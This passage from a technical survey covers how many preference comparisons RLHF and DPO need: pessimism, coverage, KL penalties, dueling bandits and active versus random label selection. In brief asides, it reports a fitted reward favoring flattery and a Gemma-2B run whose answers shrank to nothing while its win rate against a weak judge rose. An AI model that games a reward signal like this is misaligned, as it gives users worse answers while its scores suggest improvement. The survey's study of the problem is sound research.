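Zhu and colleagues describe a case where an accurate reward estimate still yields a poor policy. It has one prompt and four responses, whose scores depend on two features. The features are abstract, but one could be flattery, which lowers the true score by 1, and the other a worked example, which raises it by 0.1.

| Response | Flattery | Worked example | True score | Fitted score after an unlucky label |
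|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | yes | no | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of the dataset's n comparisons, all but one are between A and B. Both flatter the user, so these comparisons provide evidence only about the value of a worked example. With enough of them, the estimate of that value comes very close to the true 0.1. Only the remaining comparison, between B and C, provides evidence about flattery.

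C is the better response, but a judge picks B 27% of the time. When that happens, the data contain one comparison in favor of flattery and none against it. The maximum-likelihood estimate then raises the weight on flattery to about 1.36, the highest value the model's limits on the weights allow. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest estimated score, chooses A and loses one point compared with D.

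More comparisons of A with B don't help, because they contain no information about flattery. The greedy policy loses a full point in 27% of repetitions of the whole experiment, so its average shortfall approaches 0.27 as n grows.

This is consistent with the bound on the typical error. The weight on flattery is off by about 2.4, but the mistake affects only one comparison in n, so with 10,000 comparisons it adds 0.024 to the root-mean-square error. A developer who tested the reward model on new comparisons drawn in the same proportions would almost never see the mistake. The policy exposes it by choosing the response whose score depends on that one label.

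### Marking down what the data hardly cover

A method called pessimism closes this gap by choosing the response whose lowest plausible score, given the data, is highest. A response therefore loses more points when the data contain less evidence about its features. In the four-response example, a feature that differs in k of the comparisons has an uncertainty of about c/√k, where c depends on the confidence level and the constants in the bound.

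Suppose c is 10 and n is 100,000. The responses differ in flattery in only one comparison, so A loses about 10 points and falls from 1.46 to about −8.5. B falls just as far. The responses differ in whether they include a worked example in nearly all the comparisons, so D loses only 0.03 and keeps a score of about 0.07. C has neither feature and stays at 0. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses D, the best response, even though no judge compared D with anything.

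With fewer than 10,000 comparisons, D's cautious score would fall below 0 and the policy would choose C, a shortfall of only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's shortfall in this example shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

Comparisons show only differences in score, so the method measures a response's uncertainty relative to a reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the reference. A poorly chosen reference can make a response that the data covers well look completely unknown.

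In general, the guarantee for pessimism scales as √((d + log(1/δ))/n) times a coverage coefficient, which compares the features of the target policy's responses with the variation in the data. If the target policy differs from the reference in only one feature, and that feature varies in a fraction q of the comparisons (by one unit each time), the coefficient is about 1/√q. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of the coefficient, so a feature that varies in 1% of the pairs needs about 100 times as many comparisons as one that varies in all of them. A developer who wants to change a rare behavior can often use fewer labels by finding prompts that bring it out instead of collecting more random pairs.

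Only the target policy needs good coverage. In the example, D has a coefficient of about 1, and it doesn't matter that the data hardly cover A and B in relation to C. If the data cover the best policy poorly, pessimism may lower the scores of its good responses too. The guarantee then compares the result only with policies that the data cover well.

Other analyses define coverage by probabilities instead of features, using the ratio of a policy's probability of giving a response to that of the model that supplied the data. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) distinguishes global coverage, which limits this ratio for every possible policy, from local coverage, which limits it only for policies within a KL budget of the starting policy. Global coverage is a very strong requirement because a policy could always give a response that the starting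 model gives once in a million attempts, making the ratio a million. A KL budget rules out many such policies.

Developers can't compute the pessimistic score exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to approximations from offline reinforcement learning and to the KL penalty used for InstructGPT, which keeps the policy near responses that the starting model gives. The penalty differs from pessimism because a response can be common in the starting model but rare in the comparisons.

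### When one response is far better than another

The factor γ reflects how comparisons become less informative as the range of scores widens. If one response is far better than another, a judge almost always prefers it, so each label gives little information about how much better it is. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for the Bradley–Terry model equals p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the better response wins.

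| Score difference | Chance that the better response wins | Comparisons needed to match one at zero difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5,500 |

When two responses' scores differ by 5, a label carries about 38 times less information about the difference than when the scores are equal. A large lead makes it easy to see which response is better, as the counts for settling one pair show, but hard to measure the lead itself. In 1,000 comparisons, a response that leads by 5 loses about seven times, and one that leads by 6 loses two or three times. A developer who compares each of two strong responses only with a weak one will therefore find it hard to tell which strong response is better.

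The number of comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' bound grows as 1/γ². If scores can differ by up to 5, γ is about 1/150, and the bound is about 1,400 times larger than if all scores were nearly equal. Much of this increase comes from the proof, which combines the least possible information with the most possible noise, even though a pair with a lopsided result has little of either. For large samples, the variance of the estimate grows at most in proportion to 1/γ, so a factor of 38 is more realistic, though this factor still grows exponentially with the score difference.

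Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, point out that large differences are common when a question has only one correct answer. Earlier bounds for methods that collect comparisons during training all grew exponentially with the reward range, and some researchers suspected that this was unavoidable. Chen and colleagues avoid it by making the opponent stronger as training goes on. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works as follows:

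1. Use the starting model as the opponent.
2. For each prompt, take one response from the current policy and one from the opponent, and ask the judge which is better.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for policies whose own implied scores predict more wins against the opponent. The bonus encourages the policy to try responses that might be good but have little data.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, make the resulting policy the new opponent and start again from step 2.

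The proof relies on the opponent being close in quality. Let R be the reward range. If a response scores at most 1 point above the opponent's, its reward falls short of the best response's by at most 20R times the difference between the best response's chance of beating that opponent and its own. Win rates then translate into rewards without an exponential factor. Reaching a good opponent in one step could take exponentially many comparisons, so the method works in stages. Each stage improves on the last opponent by a constant amount, so about R stages are enough.

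The total number of comparisons grows, apart from logarithms, as

d × R⁷ × log(N/δ) / ε²

where N is the number of reward functions that the method considers. The seventh power is steep. Leaving out constants, R⁷ is larger than e^R until R reaches about 21, and larger than e^(2R) until R reaches about 6.6. At a range of 5, R⁷ is 78,125 and e⁵ is only 148. The result shows that exponential growth isn't inherent in learning from comparisons, but it doesn't establish a saving at moderate reward ranges. The main theorem also assumes that win probabilities are themselves linear in known features, which isn't the same as assuming linear scores. Chen and colleagues describe an extension to more general functions.

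A simplified version of SE-POPO was tested on Llama-3-8B, with another model as the judge. After three rounds, it won 73.3% of comparisons on new prompts of the same kind, compared with 72.4% for DPO repeated on fresh responses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark with a different judge, SE-POPO scored 40.1 and repeated DPO scored 36.1. The SE-POPO model's answers were slightly longer, which the method's bonus may encourage.

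A separate test shows the effect of the opponent more directly. Repeated DPO reached a 91.2% win rate against the starting model when both responses came from the latest policy, compared with 89.4% when one response always came from the starting model. In the second case, the distribution of rewards hardly moved between the second and third rounds. This fits the theory, since more wins provide little new information once a policy wins nearly every comparison. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) groups this approach with later work that also measures progress by win rates to avoid the exponential factor.

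### What a KL penalty changes

All the bounds so far grow as 1/ε², but with a KL penalty the number of comparisons needed can grow only as 1/ε. Zhao, Ye and colleagues were the first to prove this for learning from comparisons, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024).

The improvement comes from the way the policy responds to mistakes in the scores. A greedy policy switches completely from one response to another when a small error reverses their order, and it can lose about as much reward as the size of the error. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), so a small error shifts the probabilities only slightly. The penalized objective is also flat at its maximum, and a small shift away from the top therefore costs very little. In terms of the estimated and true scores,

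shortfall ≤ (1/β) × average of (estimated score − true score)²

Suppose the starting model gives each of two responses half the time, the penalty weight β is 1, and the better response's reward is higher by 1. The best policy gives the better response 73.1% of the time. If the developer estimates the reward difference as 1.2, the policy gives the better response 76.9% of the time and loses 0.0037 on the penalized objective. If the estimate is 1.1, the loss is 0.00095. Halving the error cuts the loss by nearly three-quarters because the loss is roughly proportional to the squared error. The squared error shrinks as 1/n with n comparisons, so the number needed to keep the loss below ε grows as 1/(βε).

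The shortfall in this result differs because it is measured from the best policy under the penalty, not from the highest possible reward. If the starting model gives the best response with probability p, the penalized optimum can fall short of the best reward by up to β ln(1/p). When p is 1 in 1,000, β = 0.1 allows a gap of up to 0.69. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require a β of about 0.014.

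At such a low β, the faster rate no longer helps. Zhao and colleagues proved that, for sufficiently small ε, every method needs a number of comparisons at least proportional to the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε². Ignoring constants, the penalty reduces the number of comparisons needed only when β is larger than ε. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds that match, up to logarithmic factors, on both sides of this crossover. These results apply to finite sets of prompts and responses, with numerical rewards instead of comparisons. A developer who wants nearly the highest possible reward, and not just the best policy near the starting model, should expect to need on the order of 1/ε² comparisons.

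The faster rate also depends on coverage. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm has two stages. It first collects comparisons between responses from the starting model and fits a rough reward. It then tunes an intermediate policy on that reward, collects more comparisons from the new policy, and fits the reward again on all the data. Apart from constants, the two stages need

(D²/β²) × e^B × log N comparisons, then (1/(βε)) × e^B × log N comparisons

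B is the upper limit on the rewards, so the exponential dependence on reward range remains. The true reward must be among the candidate reward functions, and log N measures how many distinguishable candidates there are. For linear rewards, log N is roughly d, up to logarithmic factors. The coverage coefficient D² measures how much two candidate rewards can disagree on any one response, relative to their average disagreement on the starting model's responses.

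Because ε appears only in the second stage, demanding more accuracy doesn't increase the number of comparisons needed for coverage. That number can still be very large. With linear rewards, D² is at best about d, so the first stage needs on the order of d² comparisons. For d = 4,000, β = 1 and all constants set to 1, that is 16 million, compared with 400,000 from the ordinary formula at ε = 0.1. The two-stage method needs fewer comparisons than the ordinary formula only when ε is below about 0.016. With an effective dimension of 40, the first stage would need only about 1,600 comparisons, and that threshold would rise to about 0.15.

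In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) reached the 1/ε rate from a fixed dataset under a weaker condition. Because they use pessimism, the data need to cover only the best penalized policy. They also proved that the number of samples needed must grow as coverage of that policy gets worse. Their main analysis uses numerical rewards, but they extend it to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

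Pessimism isn't necessary when there is a KL penalty. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, fit the scores and compute the policy that would be best if those scores were correct. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no such policy can make a response more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the starting model does. Comparisons that cover the starting model's responses therefore also cover, to a limited extent, every policy the method could choose. In the four-response example, the dataset never includes D, so if the starting model gives all four responses equally often, the comparisons don't cover its responses and a KL penalty wouldn't make up for the missing ones.

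Unusually, Wu and colleagues state their constants. For comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, a sufficient number is

6 × (1/β) × e^(2/β + 1) × coverage × log(N/δ) / ε

With β = 1, perfect coverage, ε = 0.1 and a log N of 4,000, the formula gives about 4.8 million comparisons. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, it gives more than 10¹⁵. No developer needs that many labels, so a proven guarantee can be very loose even when its rate in ε is good. In a small simulation with six responses and β = 1, Wu and colleagues' greedy method learned almost as quickly as methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses.

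Later work has removed some of these conditions, but not yet all of them at once for comparisons. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reaches the 1/ε rate without assuming coverage by choosing new responses during training, but it analyzes numerical rewards. Its bound depends on how often new responses can contradict predictions from earlier data. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes that dependence for greedy learning from Bradley–Terry comparisons, but its bound still depends exponentially on 1/β. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that pessimism can remove a similar exponential factor when an algorithm makes a series of decisions and observes numerical rewards.

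## Choosing each comparison in light of earlier answers

Most bounds for learning a policy assume that the comparisons arrive in one or two large batches. A developer who reads the answers as they come in can save labels by generating new responses from the improved model and by skipping pairs whose results they can already predict from earlier answers. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, a system that used both methods matched conventional tuning with a tenth of the labels. It is less clear how much the choice of pairs contributed, because other researchers have found that random pairs work about as well.

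### Dueling bandits and their winners

The theory of choosing comparisons one at a time grew out of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, sees a numerical reward, and tries to earn as much as possible. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each time and sees only which one wins (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, 2018). Within each pair, one option beats the other with a fixed probability that the learner doesn't know. A developer faces this kind of problem when a chatbot occasionally shows users two answers in different styles and asks which they prefer, with the styles as the options.

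With numerical rewards, the best option is the one that pays most on average. With comparisons, "best" needs a definition. The most natural candidate is the Condorcet winner, an option that beats each of the others more than half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest score is always a Condorcet winner. In general there may be none, even when every user has perfectly consistent tastes. Take three styles and three equally large groups of users:

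| Users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Brief | Warm | Thorough |
| One third | Warm | Thorough | Brief |
| One third | Thorough | Brief | Warm |

Two-thirds of users prefer brief responses to warm ones, two-thirds prefer warm to thorough, and two-thirds prefer thorough to brief. Each style loses to another, so there is no Condorcet winner, and collecting more labels only confirms the cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons on each pair would give all three styles the same score and predict a 50–50 split for every pair, although each actual split is 67 to 33.

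One way around this is the Copeland score, which is the number of other options that an option beats more than half the time. Any option with the highest score is a Copeland winner. At least one always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner. In the cycle, each style scores 1, so all three tie. The Copeland score counts a 51% win the same as a 99% win, so a tiny change in one close pair can change the winner. There is no limit to how many comparisons it may take to settle that pair.

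Game theory offers another definition of a winner, the von Neumann winner, which always exists. It is a random mix of options that wins at least half the time against any single option. In the cycle, it is an equal mix of the three styles. A policy can produce such a mix because it already assigns probabilities to responses, but a user who wanted brief answers would get them only a third of the time.

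### Low regret and finding the winner

A developer may want the winner's name, or may mainly want users to see good answers while the learning goes on. For the second aim, researchers measure regret, which adds up how far the chosen options fall short of the best one:

regret in one round = (margin of the best option over i + margin of the best option over j) / 2

Here i and j are the two options the learner compares. Suppose style A beats style B 75% of the time and style C 60%. Comparing B with C adds 0.175 to the regret, and comparing A with C adds 0.05. Comparing A with itself adds no regret but also gives no information, so a learner with low regret has to stop asking questions at some point.

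A developer who pays labelers cares about sample complexity instead, because each comparison costs the same whichever options it involves. By that measure, comparing B with C may be very useful. A weaker form of regret, called weak regret, is zero whenever at least one of the two options compared is the best. It suits a product where the user picks the better answer and continues with it. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe an algorithm, Winner Stays, whose expected total weak regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

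Interleaved Filtering, one of the earliest algorithms for dueling bandits, shows how the two aims fit together. It assumes that the options have a true order, that margins don't shrink as options get further apart, and that the developer knows the total number of rounds, T. It works as follows:

1. Pick one option as the champion, and set the permitted chance of naming the wrong winner to 1/T.
2. Compare the champion with each remaining option in turn, and keep a win rate and a confidence interval for each pair.
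3. Drop an option once its interval shows that it loses to the champion.
4. If an interval shows that an option beats the champion, drop the champion, put that option in its place, and return to step 2.
5. When one option is left, use it on both sides of every remaining comparison.

The choice of 1/T keeps the cost of a mistake small. A wrong winner could add regret in every remaining round, but a loss of at most T with a probability of 1/T averages out to no more than 1. The total expected regret is at most a constant times

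K × log T / (smallest margin between the best option and any other)

Regret here grows only as 1/m, where m is the margin. A rival that loses by 0.01 takes a hundred times as many comparisons to eliminate as one that loses by 0.1, but each comparison adds only a tenth as much regret, so total regret is ten times as large.

In the long run, no algorithm can avoid regret that grows in proportion to log T. RMED, a 2015 algorithm that assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, has regret of order K log T, and its constant factor matches the theoretical lower bound as T grows. Going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles log T. But when the developer assumes nothing about the preferences, general methods for finding Copeland winners need a number of comparisons that grows with K², because they have to estimate nearly every pair separately.

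### Proving that an option is the Condorcet winner

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, work out how many comparisons it takes to name the Condorcet winner when nothing else is known about the preferences. They start from a lower bound. To be right with probability 1 − δ, any method needs on average at least

(1/4) × ln(1/(4δ)) × (sum over all losing options of 1/m²)

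comparisons, where m is the largest margin by which that option loses to anything. For the earlier list of sixteen responses in which the better one always wins 75% of the time, the bound at 95% confidence is 97 comparisons. For the finely graded Bradley–Terry list, it is about 1,900, mostly because of the runner-up, which loses only to the winner and only narrowly.

Earlier guarantees assumed that the winner has to beat every rival directly, so the number of comparisons they require grows with 1/m², where m is the winner's margin over a rival. Many of these comparisons can be unnecessary. Suppose A beats B only 51% of the time, A beats C 75% of the time, and C beats B 75% of the time. Settling A against B directly takes about 15,000 comparisons by Hoeffding's formula. But 30 comparisons are enough to show that B loses to C, and 30 more to show that C loses to A. After these 60 comparisons,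 the developer can be 95% confident that if there is a Condorcet winner, it is A.

The shortcut works only if that assumption holds. If B beat A 51% of the time, the three options would form a cycle with no Condorcet winner. The same 60 comparisons would probably give the same results, and the developer would name A with unjustified confidence.

In a long list, the learner also has to find out which rival beats each losing option clearly. Saad and colleagues show that the total is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of the cost of direct comparisons with the winner and the sum of two other costs:

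certification = log(1/δ) × (sum over losing options of 1/m²)

exploration = (sum over losing options of K/(s m²)) + log(1/δ) × (largest value of K/(s m²))

For each losing option, s is the number of rivals that beat it by a margin of at least m. If ten rivals out of a hundred do, a randomly chosen rival has a one-in-ten chance of being one of them, so the search contributes a factor of K/s. Looking for the strongest possible rival reduces the number of comparisons needed for certification but increases the number needed for exploration, and the formula uses the best compromise.

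Suppose there are 100 options, and the winner beats every other option only 51% of the time, but each losing option has ten rivals that beat it 75% of the time. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, direct comparison at 95% confidence takes about three million comparisons, while certification and exploration together take about 21,000. The omitted factors could cancel much of this reduction, since one of the logarithms is raised to the sixth power.

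Their algorithm doesn't need to know the margins. It guesses a budget of comparisons and scores each option on both its result against the toughest opponent the algorithm can find and a typical bad result against the remaining options. It then drops the lowest-scoring eighth and repeats. If the final evidence is too weak, it doubles the budget and starts again. Saad and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better in general. For any set of preferences without exact ties, they can rearrange who beats whom so that the losing margins stay the same size but become hard to find.

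In the simulations with 64 options, an older method that searches for strong rivals could be competitive with the new one. As the list grew to 900 options, the number of comparisons the older method needed rose much faster than the new method's.

### When the options depend on the prompt

The possible responses from a language model differ with every prompt, so counting how often each response wins isn't enough. Researchers call this problem a contextual dueling bandit. The learner receives a prompt, proposes two responses, receives the judge's preference between them, and updates a reward model or policy that also applies to other prompts. Regret is then the total shortfall of the policies used during learning.

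The trade-off between earning and learning now arises in deciding which response to compare with the one that currently looks best. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes two ways to decide. One picks another strong response, which refines the ranking near the top. The other picks the response whose chance of winning is most uncertain, which gives the reward model more information about unfamiliar responses. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two.

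Many bandit algorithms follow the principle of optimism, which means trying options that might be very good given what the learner doesn't know. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, construct a case in which optimism fails. It has three responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The algorithm measures its uncertainty relative to a reference, which in this case is mostly the good response.

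If the first comparison leaves out the good response, both bad ones look promising because their rewards relative to it are unknown. The algorithm then samples the bad responses and compares them with each other. These comparisons give no information about how either compares with the good one, so both continue to look promising. With a reward range of 1 and a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying half a point or more below the best for about 11,000 rounds.

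Always comparing new responses with those from a fixed reference policy doesn't solve the problem either, because a weak reference policy yields uninformative labels, as in Chen and colleagues' work. Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the latest policy with one from the policy just before it, and updating the reference each round. For a single prompt, and under an assumption about how far the starting model is from human preferences, they prove that regret with this method grows only polynomially in all the quantities involved. At a penalty weight of 0.1, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

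### Fresh responses improve the data

A developer can improve the data even without a special rule for choosing pairs, by drawing both responses from the latest policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyze the simplest version of this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a judge labels them, and DPO fits the next policy to the new batch. The KL penalty still measures distance from the starting model.

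Their explanation is that coverage improves during training. The first batch has to be large enough to learn something from the starting model's responses. The fitted policy's responses then resemble the target's more closely, so the next batch of the same size gives more information about the differences that matter. The error shrinks by a constant factor each round until random noise in the labels becomes the main source of error.

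Let C measure how badly the starting model covers the target, so that C is about 100 if some relevant feature varies a hundred times less among its responses. Let ε be the permitted error in the policy's weights. Leaving out constants, Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case any offline method needs at least

C / ε² comparisons

The on-policy requirement has been summarized as C × ln(1/ε). For C = 100 and ε = 0.01, the offline figure is 1,000,000 and the on-policy figure is about 460, which would be a reduction by a factor of more than 2,000.

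But 460 is only the cost of overcoming poor coverage. Their full result also includes the ordinary cost of precision, and the number of comparisons that is enough is the larger of

C × ln(R/ε) and R² / ε²

where R limits how far the target's weights can be from the starting model's. If R were 1, the second term would be 10,000. It can't be that small here, because C is at most e^(2R), so a C of 100 requires an R of at least 2.3. The second term is then about 53,000, and on-policy learning saves a factor of about 19. Asking for more accuracy doesn't increase that factor, since both requirements now grow as 1/ε². On-policy data therefore removes most of the penalty for bad coverage, but a precise answer still takes many labels.

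The analysis assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy whose log-probabilities depend linearly on known features. Under a slightly stronger condition on coverage, it also suggests dividing a comparison budget into large batches at the start, when coverage is bad, smaller ones in the middle, and a large one at the end to average out the noise. Kim and colleagues also describe a hybrid that replaces half of each batch with prompts and responses picked in advance to vary in every feature. In theory it needs only two rounds and doesn't depend on the starting model's coverage.

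Their experiments show a benefit from fresh responses but don't measure how many labels fresh responses save. They tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a reward model as the judge and scored it on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusting for answer length. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised the score from 32.0 to 45.4, while offline DPO, with three passes over a fixed dataset, raised it to 41.3. But the on-policy model got new labels in each round, so it used about three times as many. After its first round, when both models had used the same number of labels, it scored 39.8, slightly below the offline model, which had trained on its labels three times.

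### A tenth of the labels

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared offline and on-policy learning with equal numbers of labels. They tuned a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and collected one comparison per prompt. To simulate the judge, they used a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. They converted its scores for the two responses into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, then drew the winner at random using that probability, so the labels were noisy.

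The researchers developed four algorithms and tuned the settings of each:

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair that gets a label | When the models change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | Two random responses | After all labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest model, replaced every 25,600 labels | Two random responses | Retrained from the start each period |
| Online RLHF | Latest model | Two at random out of sixteen | After every 64 labels |
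| Information-directed exploration | Latest model | The two out of sixteen with the most uncertain result | After every 64 labels |

The two online algorithms also use responses that the judge never labels. After each batch of labels, the reward model scores sixteen responses to each of 64 additional prompts, and the policy learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a change they call an affirmative nudge. The policy update normally raises the probability of a response in proportion to how far its estimated chance of winning exceeds one half, and lowers it if the chance is below one half. They add a small positive number to this signal, so that the total across a pair of responses is slightly positive.

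The information-directed version chooses pairs by estimating where its reward model is uncertain. It adds 100 small networks on top of the shared language model, each of which makes its own prediction by combining a fixed random function with a part that learns from the labels. The networks' predictions converge where the labels provide enough evidence and continue to differ elsewhere. For each prompt, the algorithm checks all 120 pairs among the sixteen responses and sends the judge the pair whose predicted win probability varies most across the networks.

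Picking pairs on which the networks' predictions vary most differs from picking pairs whose result is hard to predict. If all 100 networks put a pair at 50%, the variance is zero. The reward model treats the pair as a true tie, and another label would teach it little. If half of the networks predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16. A label would then show which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

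Asghari and colleagues measured each tuned model's win rate, which is how often the simulated judge preferred it to the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration reached the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. This tenfold saving was measured, but the same simulator produced both the labels and the win rates. Real judges may disagree in ways that don't fit a Bradley–Terry model.

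The paper's more striking figure, a thousandfold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each algorithm's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. According to the curves, a million chosen labels would match a billion offline ones. With one label for each of 200,000 prompts, the data stop 5,000 times short of a billion.

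The forecast depends heavily on the ratio between the two values of b. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold saving at a million imply a ratio of about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. Either curve could also deviate from the formula before it got that far.

It is harder to tell how much of the tenfold saving comes from on-policy data and how much from the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues plot all four algorithms but quantify the saving only for the complete system. Both online versions do much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration does best. The gap between the two online algorithms nearly isolates the effect of how pairs are chosen, because both generate sixteen responses with the latest model and differ mainly in which two the judge sees. Their reward models also differ slightly, but the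 researchers found that the more complex design didn't help the other algorithms.

The gap between offline and online RLHF reflects the online version's nudge and continuous updates as well as its fresh responses. Comparing against periodic RLHF can't separate these effects at 20,000 labels, because periodic RLHF still uses responses from the starting model until 25,600 labels. The experiment therefore supports a large benefit from online training as a whole and a further benefit from choosing pairs, but it doesn't show how much of the tenfold saving comes from each.

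### When random pairs do as well

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing comparisons for language models reported cutting the number needed by a factor of two to five. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent reduction. The researchers tuned small models with online DPO, so both methods they compared used fresh responses and differed only in how they selected what to label. One method picked pairs at random. The other, active preference learning, first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then picked the pairs from those prompts for which the model's own implied rewards differed most.

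The table gives win rates against the starting model when the aim was harmless answers, averaged over three runs. Each cell shows random selection first and active selection second. Beaver is a reward model for safety, DeBERTa is a small and weak reward model, Skywork is a strong one, and GPT-5-mini is a language model from OpenAI.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
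| Beaver | 86% / 88% | 60% / 61% | 55% / 76% |
| DeBERTa | 74% / 97% | 98% / 97% | 79% / 97% |
| Skywork | 77% / 73% | 61% / 62% | 74% / 73% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86% / 79% | 85% / 66% | 69% / 65% |

With the two stronger judges, active selection was at best one point ahead, and with GPT-5-mini it was behind on all three models. Active selection's three large leads came with weaker judges, in settings where some of the runs with random selection collapsed. Results from random selection varied so much in those settings that averages over three runs are weak evidence.

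A high win rate with a weak judge can also be misleading. In one run with Beaver judging Gemma-2B, the model's answers shrank from about 200 characters to nothing, while its win rate rose above 70%. Active selection seemed to protect Gemma-2B from such failures. With the same judge, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while active selection left it unchanged.

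Oh and colleagues suggest that the latest model's responses are already so informative that a random pair is hard to improve on. This would explain their result, but choosing pairs still helped in Asghari and colleagues' online RLHF, where the random pairs also came from fresh responses. The selection rules may account for the difference. A model can phrase a good answer in many ways, so unpredictable wording doesn't imply uncertainty about quality. When a pair has a large gap in implied reward, the policy already predicts a winner, so the label is informative mainly when that prediction is wrong. Asghari and colleagues' rule instead selects pairs on which reward models disagree. They also tried online learning without a reward model, as in DPO, and it did much worse than their version with one.

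Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a wide confidence interval alone isn't a good enough reason to ask for a comparison. Suppose the score difference for one pair lies between 0.5 and 3.5, and for another between −0.2 and 0.4. The first interval is much wider, but only the second pair's winner is still in doubt, so their rule selects that pair for the next label. The rule compares the uncertainty about each pair with the size of the score difference, and in their experiments it produced more accurate reward models than rules based only on uncertainty.

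Their goal, however, is to predict the winner of every pair in a dataset correctly, and the best pair for an accurate reward model may not be the best one for improving the policy. Misranking two nearly equal responses does the policy little harm, while the exact size of a large lead can matter because it affects how the reward model scores other responses. Asghari and colleagues' rule would probably choose the first pair, since its win probability could be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

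Choosing pairs based on earlier answers clearly works when the list of items is fixed. In simulations with 100 items in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025), random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to do better than an adaptive tournament that used fewer than 2,500. This approach has less room to help with language models, because the responses keep changing, each label already affects many other predictions, and pretraining has taught the model much of what people like. The experiments in *ActiveDPO* (2025) are consistent with this: selection methods performed more alike on larger models and on very noisy data. The data that worked best also depended on the model being tuned. Oh and colleagues tested nothing above seven billion parameters, so neither their result nor the tenfold saving on a nine-billion-parameter model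 shows what would happen with the largest models.

Selection also takes computing time. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, one cycle of labeling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs. Asghari and colleagues' rule should add less, because their random version already generates sixteen responses per prompt and the extra networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%. A few minutes of computing is easy to justify if a doctor has to provide each label, but harder when a reward model supplies the labels for almost nothing, as in most of these experiments.

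## How preference tuning improves with more labels

A developer who has 10,000 comparisons may want to know how much another 10,000 would improve the model. Theoretical guarantees are usually too loose to answer this, so researchers have trained models on datasets of different sizes and measured the results. In most of these experiments, returns diminish quickly: a tenfold increase in comparisons brings a modest gain, and the next tenfold increase brings an equal or smaller one. Some large datasets of unreliable labels do not improve the model at all.

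### Why a higher score can mean worse answers

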